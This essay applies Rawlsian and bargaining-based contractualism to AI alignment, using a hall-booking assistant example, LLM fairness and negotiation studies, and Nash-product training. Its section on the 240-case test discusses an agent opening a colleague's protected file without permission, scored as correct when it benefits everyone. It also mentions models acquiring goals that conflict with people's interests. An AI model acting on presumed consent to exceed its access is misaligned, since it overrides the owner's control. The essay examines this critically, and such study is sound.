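In the main experiments, people often chose divisions that made everyone's value as equal as possible. The models rarely did so unless the division was also envy-free, meaning that nobody preferred someone else's share. They used maximin mainly to choose between envy-free divisions. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of divisions instead of asking them to devise one, two of the four consistently chose equality. All four also changed their answers when assigned the role of a recipient, while people's answers did not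 change significantly.

These models are now old, and current ones may divide goods quite differently. The difference between devising a division and choosing one still calls for caution, because Rawls's parties also choose from a list. If a model favours one principle when it devises its own options and another when it chooses from a list, a theorist has to decide which answer to use.

Using a different model might also change the answer. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weighted moral considerations differently. The more capable models also departed further from a human baseline, though the samples were small. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models would divert a runaway trolley and the other declined to choose, but the trolley problem is famous and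 was probably in the training data of all eight.

Neuman recommends using models only as advisers. They could find neglected arguments or check whether a judgment changes when two groups swap places. But a government that asked a model what a community thinks would not have consulted the community. A model that works for an organisation for a long time may acquire goals that conflict with other people's interests. Neuman suggests that the original position would then have to hide from choosers whether they are human or artificial.

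### Does the veil suit a single system?

Rawls designed the original position for the basic structure of society, which people can't easily leave and which seems very different from a booking assistant. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that philosophers disagree about how far the basic structure extends. Some include only institutions with the legal power to coerce people, which leaves out private companies. Others go by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives.

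The difference principle also means something different when we apply it to a single system. Rawls's least advantaged are the people with the poorest prospects in society as a whole. In the harvesting game, they are the players with the fewest trees, who may be wealthy outside the game. If B's members are rich but have few hours in the hall, an assistant that gives priority to whoever has the fewest hours will help rich people at the expense of poorer ones. Rawls's parties also secure equal basic liberties before they consider incomes, and the game has no such step.

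In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in some contexts, and that systems in those contexts must therefore meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. This is convincing for a system that helps decide who gets parole or medical care, because people can't avoid the institutions that use it, but less so for an assistant that two clubs can quickly replace.

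A developer can also use a veil without adopting the rest of Rawls's theory. An exercise like the one in the ventilator experiments could help show whether a rule favours the people who wrote it, and it requires no view about the basic structure of society. But several principles may pass this check, so it won't determine which one to adopt.

Rawls's parties can't revise their choice, whereas developers regularly change their systems. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, think researchers should focus less on involving people in training AI and more on holding it accountable to the people its decisions affect. They compare AI systems with unelected decision-makers such as public health officials. People can usually accept these officials' controversial decisions because elected bodies oversee them and because the officials can give reasons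 that others may contest. A choice behind a veil could be one of those reasons. But a person who loses out, like the owner of Dworkin's painting, can fairly ask why her ignorance should have mattered, and under Schuster and Kilov's proposal someone would have to answer her.

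## Using bargaining to decide how AI systems should act

Instead of choosing rules for the hall's booking assistant behind a veil, a developer could let groups A and B negotiate the rules themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends a general version of this approach, in which each AI system follows standards that its stakeholders could agree on for its particular role. A booking assistant and a self-driving car would therefore follow different standards.

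Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the common practice of training a model on many people's combined ratings of its answers. If users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up their responses may measure enjoyment, but it ignores the writers, who might reasonably have a veto. If most raters don't notice an insult aimed at a minority, the model will learn to treat the insult as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone will build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, because every developer able to do so answers to investors and governments with narrower aims.

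Negotiated standards require less of people, because a company, its customers and its critics can each take part for selfish reasons, as long as each expects to gain. They can also agree on general requirements for a system's behaviour without discussing every detail of how developers train it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their approach contractualist in a broad sense that includes Gauthier as well as Rawls. They say it "may be enough" that every stakeholder benefits relative to a fair starting point, with some symmetry conditions. But they lean towards a more demanding view, on which developers must justify a system's standards to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Mutual benefit is enough only if the starting point is fair, and they leave open how to determine whether it is.

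### When there is no agreement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several answers for when stakeholders fail to agree. One is to use standards that people would have agreed to, which saves the time and expense of negotiating. That helps when the parties are merely busy, but if A and B have already negotiated without agreeing, the assistant would be enforcing terms that at least one of them has refused.

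Another answer is that the parties can often use separate systems. If A and B can't agree on how a shared assistant should write their newsletters, each can use its own, and they lose only the savings from sharing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this doesn't work when one party's system harms the other, as when two assistants compete for the same hours. They warn that such cases can end in destructive conflict or exploitation, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards to avoid the worst results.

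They also point out that the alternative, maximising everybody's combined preferences, is worse because it requires people to agree on how much each person's preferences count, or else lets a few people decide. A and B could easily agree that no assistant may cancel another group's booking, even if they couldn't agree on how much an hour is worth to either of them. This is a good argument for starting with modest rules, but it helps less with gambling nights, which B regards as wrong on any terms.

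### Approximating the ideal bargain

People can't negotiate every decision an AI assistant makes, even if they are willing to. According to the psychological theory of resource-rational contractualism, when people can't negotiate, they use shortcuts that approximate what they would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes building AI systems that use such shortcuts too.

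Suppose B asks the assistant for an extra hour on Friday, when A has a booking but usually leaves early. The assistant could follow a stored rule that nobody may use another group's hours. It could simulate a bargain by working out what A and B each want and what they would probably agree to. Or it could message both groups and let them settle it, which is slowest but needs the least guesswork. Levine and colleagues want the assistant to choose among such methods based on how unusual the case is and how much is at stake.

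Rules remain useful in this design because the assistant knows what they are for. In one example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A police officer who doesn't know this will sensibly enforce the ban. An assistant that knew about the agreement, and understood that the rule stands in for such agreements, could recognise the party as an exception. It could also work out a new rule when circumstances change and store it for later use.

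Some shortcuts approximate the bargain better than others. Levine and colleagues suggest that a system could use stored weights for people's welfare, and that equal weights might be a reasonable default. In the hall example, maximising the equally weighted sum of the groups' utilities, 2*x* and √(1 − *x*), gives A 94 per cent of the hours, while the Nash solution gives it 67 per cent. The product of the utilities is 0.77 under the Nash solution, 0.71 with an even split and only 0.47 with equal weights. The crude rule of sharing the hours evenly is therefore a much better approximation here than the more sophisticated-looking weighted sum.

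### Subtracting the cost of thinking

To say which method is best, Levine and colleagues suggest treating the Nash solution as the ideal. If method *m* leads to arrangement *x*<sub>m</sub>, each of the *N* people affected gains Δ*u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>) compared with not cooperating. Using the method costs *C*(*m*, *x*<sub>m</sub>) in computing, storage and time spent asking people questions. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

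Δ*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>) × Δ*u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>) × … × Δ*u*<sub>N</sub>(*x*<sub>m</sub>) − *C*(*m*, *x*<sub>m</sub>)

This gives a system a reason to gather information. If the assistant isn't sure how much B minds losing its first few hours, it should ask whenever the answer is likely to raise the product by more than asking would lower it.

But the subtraction undoes one of the main attractions of Nash's rule, which is that it gives the same answer whatever scale we use for each party's utility. Suppose the assistant can divide the hall evenly by a rule that costs nothing, or simulate a bargain at a cost of 0.03 and find the Nash solution:

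| | If A's utility is 2*x* | If A's utility is *x*/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product under the even split | 0.707 | 0.071 |
| Product under the Nash solution | 0.770 | 0.077 |
| Nash solution minus the cost of 0.03 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Method the assistant should use | Simulated bargain | Rule |

The two columns describe the same preferences and the same computing bill, but A gets two-thirds of the hours in one and half in the other. The results differ because the columns use different units, and Nash showed that the choice of units is arbitrary.

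The number of people also distorts the product of their gains. If two people each gain 0.5, the product is 0.25, but if ten people each gain 0.5, it is about 0.001. A system that weighs this product against a fixed penalty for thinking would think less about the dispute that affects more people. If each person gains 2 instead, the product is 4 for two people and 1,024 for ten, so the system would think far more about the larger group's dispute.

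A developer could avoid both the arbitrary units and the subtraction by using percentages. The Nash solution raises the product by about 9 per cent over the even split on either scale, so the assistant could simulate a bargain whenever it expected an improvement of more than, say, 5 per cent. But the percentage would be the same if everyone's gains were a thousandth as large, so the assistant would think as hard about who gets the last biscuit as about who gets a hospital bed. Levine and colleagues want it to think harder when the stakes are high. To do that, it has to compare the parties' gains with the cost of computing, which requires a common scale. Money would provide one, but then the assistant would tend to think harder about rich people's disputes.

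Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and say that much of their approach would still hold under a different account of what makes an agreement good. The idea of saving effort on easy cases doesn't depend on the Nash product. But a developer who uses the formula has to make interpersonal comparisons and should explain how.

### The test with 240 cases

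Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can choose a suitable method when asked. They wrote 130 cases based on earlier psychological research and used them to develop their prompts. They then wrote 240 cases that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, might face in its work. For example, an agent needs a protected file on a shared drive but can't reach the file's owner, a research collaborator, and must decide whether to open it without permission.

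In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule normally protects. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone, so following the rule and imagining a negotiation lead to the same answer. The researchers gave four models each of four prompts, and measured effort by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time:

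| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare answer | Nearly perfect | Reasonable, but noticeably lower | Very few |
| Reasoning from rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
| A simulated negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choosing between rules and negotiation first | Nearly perfect | High | In between |

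When the models chose their own method, they tended to use rules for the easy cases and to simulate negotiation for the hard ones. So they could tell the two kinds of case apart fairly well, which saved effort. The prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, most.

The researchers, however, wrote the correct answers themselves and based them on the bargaining standard. In hard cases, they counted as correct whatever would produce mutual benefit, which is also what they told the model to look for in the negotiation prompt. Someone who thinks an agent should never open a protected file without permission would mark the same answers differently, and the rule-based prompt would then do best. The experiment is good evidence that models can apply the bargaining standard, but it can't show that the standard is right.

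Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that opening the file benefits its owner by 1 if she would have consented and harms her by 20 if she wouldn't. On average, she gains only if the chance she would have consented is above about 95 per cent. An agent that was right about consent nine times in ten would score well on a test like this and still do her more harm than good. Levine and colleagues don't claim that their cases represent an agent's normal work. Half of the cases are hard, and if hard cases were much rarer in practice, always following the rule would look considerably better.

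### Predicting what people would accept

An assistant that simulates a bargain has to represent people who aren't there. Unlike a group member who imagines the negotiation, a language model has no stake in who gets the hours, but it may have a different bias.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of language models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer had trained further to give responses people approve of. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In a bargaining game based on Rubinstein's, it did better in 75 of 79 comparisons.

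The further training helped in simpler settings, such as games played only once, choices between lotteries, and the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues think it teaches a model how people believe they should behave. Real negotiators also bluff, retaliate and remember how the other side treated them, and these behaviors matter more as a game goes on.

This bias might not matter to a theorist who wants to know what ideally rational people would agree to, since such people wouldn't retaliate out of spite. But the agent with the protected file is relying on the consent of one particular colleague. If she is still annoyed about the last time someone opened her files, a model that treats her as reasonable will predict her answer wrongly. Asking her directly would be safer whenever the decision can wait.

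### Training a model on several groups' ratings

Developers could also use bargaining theory when they train a model. In 2024 Zhong and colleagues proposed a method that learns a separate reward for each group of people and then trains a model to maximise the product of the groups' gains. They called it pessimistic because it uses cautious estimates of the rewards where there is little data.

A small example shows what the product changes. Two groups rate two versions of an assistant, and their gains are measured from the version they use now:

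| | First group's gain | Second group's gain | Sum | Product | Product if the second group's gains are 5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 54 |
| Version 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 36 |

A developer who maximises the sum chooses Version 1, which does almost nothing for the second group, while one who maximises the product chooses Version 2. In the last column, the developer measures the second group's gains from a worse starting point, such as having no assistant at all. The product is now higher for Version 1, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The developer can't determine which starting point to use from ratings alone, because raters usually compare two answers. Their comparisons provide evidence about how much better one answer is than the other, but not about how much better either is than no answer.

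*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and classes Nash bargaining among the "non-game" methods. The label fits even though the idea comes from game theory, because a developer who multiplies the groups' gains together solves a single optimisation problem in which no group makes a move. Cai and colleagues find that methods of this kind make models fairer and stop one group from dominating, but that the results depend strongly on how the developer combines the groups' rewards.

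Some methods treat the groups as players who may misreport what they want. Bargaining solutions give people a reason to do this. If group B pretended that each extra hour was worth as much to it as the first, the Nash solution would give it half the hours instead of a third. Its true utility would rise from 0.58 to 0.71, at A's expense. A developer who trains a model on the Nash product therefore needs honest raters or a way to check their reports.

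### Language models as negotiators

A developer could give each group its own AI representative and let the representatives negotiate, instead of calculating a bargaining solution. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) studied negotiations in which one language model played all three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group.

In the main experiment, the model was Qwen3-Next-80B. One representative publicly asked for a plan. Another, the proposer, then chose the only plan that would go to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback. One game had these payoffs:

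| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered plan | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requesting group's representative voted no because its group would have lost 9 points under that plan, and everyone received the fallback. The proposer could have gotten 57 points for its group by offering the other compromise. It therefore failed by its own selfish standard, because it didn't consider that the others could refuse.

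A bargaining theorist would probably also recommend the requested plan from this list. If we ignore lotteries between plans, the product of its gains over the fallback is 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880, compared with 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 for the other compromise. The offered plan has the largest total, 181 points against 169, but Nash's theory excludes it because one group would do worse than its fallback.

Ali ran 60 such games, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies received the same request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one saw the last column of the table, which shows how many groups each plan would benefit. The three groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 6 of the 60 games without the column and 31 with it, an increase of about 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59).

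The voters caused none of the failures. They passed all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. In all 60 games, that group had already asked for a plan that would have left all three groups better off, so a procedure that put its request to the vote would have worked to everyone's benefit each time. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would have done so half the time. Even with the extra column, the proposer did little better than that.

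In most games, these representatives ended up at the fallback when they could all have done better, even though they knew every payoff and had only four plans to consider. Nash's bargainers never do this, so a simulated negotiation can be a poor guide to the ideal one. A developer who saw only the votes might wrongly conclude that the groups had nothing to gain from cooperating.

In an earlier study, Ali compared voting rules using GPT-4.1. Twelve games involved a conflict of interest, and each had exactly one plan that would benefit all three groups. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 made one group worse off. Under unanimity, only 2 passed, and both benefited all three groups. Applying unanimity to the votes cast under majority rule would have blocked all 15 harmful offers. Across a larger set of 18 games, including some without conflict, unanimity raised the worst-off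 group's payoff by about 5 points out of 100.

These results suggest that a veto is better at protecting each group than at helping the groups find a good agreement. They come from small games with one final offer. Both models date from 2025, so newer models may find the compromises without help. But better negotiators wouldn't remove the difference between the voting rules, because under majority rule the two representatives who gain from the offered plan in the table would still have good reason to vote for it.

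### Who sets the fallback point

Whoever decides what happens if the parties don't agree has a large influence on the result of a bargain, and AI creates new possibilities for what that could be. Suppose that if A and B can't agree, each will use its own AI assistant to book hours as they appear on the website. A has paid for a faster assistant, so A would get 80 per cent of the hours and B would get 10 per cent, with the rest lost to cancelled bookings.

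The fallback is now worth 1.6 to A and about 0.32 to B. The Nash solution maximises (2*x* − 1.6)(√(1 − *x*) − 0.32), which gives A about 85 per cent of the hours, compared with 67 per cent when the fallback was a locked hall. B's share falls from a third to about 15 per cent because the fallback is now a race, even though the race never takes place.

Levine and colleagues measure gains from a "non-cooperative baseline" and require that agreements be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. A's faster assistant doesn't obviously involve any of these. Gauthier's proviso would exclude at least part of A's advantage, because A gains by leaving B with fewer hours than B would have had without A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could say that the race isn't a fair starting point. Either reply uses a moral standard to correct the starting point before bargaining begins.

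In practice, the company that builds a system will probably choose the baseline, perhaps without noticing. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026), a study of how people might negotiate the settings of AI systems that make decisions about fairness, observes that system designers almost always fix these settings alone. It proposes a contract that sets how much disparity between groups to tolerate, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up. If the parties can't agree and the designer's original settings stay in force, the designer loses little by waiting.

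### Who speaks for the absent

The simulations in *Bargaining Over Bias* have 20 stakeholders and measure welfare by adding up their satisfaction. Someone the system later denies a loan may not be among them. Ali's games could also leave out people the decision affects. Suppose a fourth group would lose 15 points under the requested plan. If that group had no representative, the other three would still have good reason to approve the plan unanimously.

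Simulated bargaining has an advantage over a meeting because it is easy to add representatives. An assistant can include the hall's neighbours even if none of them has heard of the assistant. But somebody has to decide whom to include and how to count them. If A's musicians and A's dancers each get a representative with A's preferences, the Nash solution maximises (2*x*)²√(1 − *x*), and A's share rises from 67 to 80 per cent. B could respond by splitting in two as well. A developer might prevent this by counting individuals instead of groups, but then the larger group will usually do better.

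Future people and animals are harder to include. Nobody can ask people who will live 200 years from now what they would accept, so the designer of their simulated representative has to choose its demands. The representative also needs a fallback, meaning the outcome for future people if no agreement is reached. If that fallback is whatever the present generation would do without an agreement, the other parties control future people's starting position.

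### Impartial deliberation instead

In their 2026 commentary on the psychological theory, Gabriel and Franklin, who helped write the proposal for AI, suggest changing that proposal. They would centre the theory on impartial deliberation and use this version both to identify principles for AI systems and to guide the systems in reasoning efficiently about moral questions.

This would keep the most practical part of the original design, since an assistant could still follow stored rules in ordinary cases and think harder about unusual ones. But its rules would approximate what people would accept after reasoning impartially, rather than what they would settle for given their alternatives. Impartial deliberators would have no reason to give A more hours because it had bought a faster assistant or found two people to speak for it. They could also consider the neighbours' interests without first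 asking what the neighbours had to offer.

The change has a drawback for designers. The Nash product gives a system something definite to maximise once someone has supplied the utilities and the fallback point, whereas impartial people can still disagree about whether to maximise the average or protect whoever does worst. They might also disagree about the protected file. Some would let an agent open it whenever the owner would probably consent, and others would want a rule that colleagues can rely on without wondering what an agent has assumed they would agree to.
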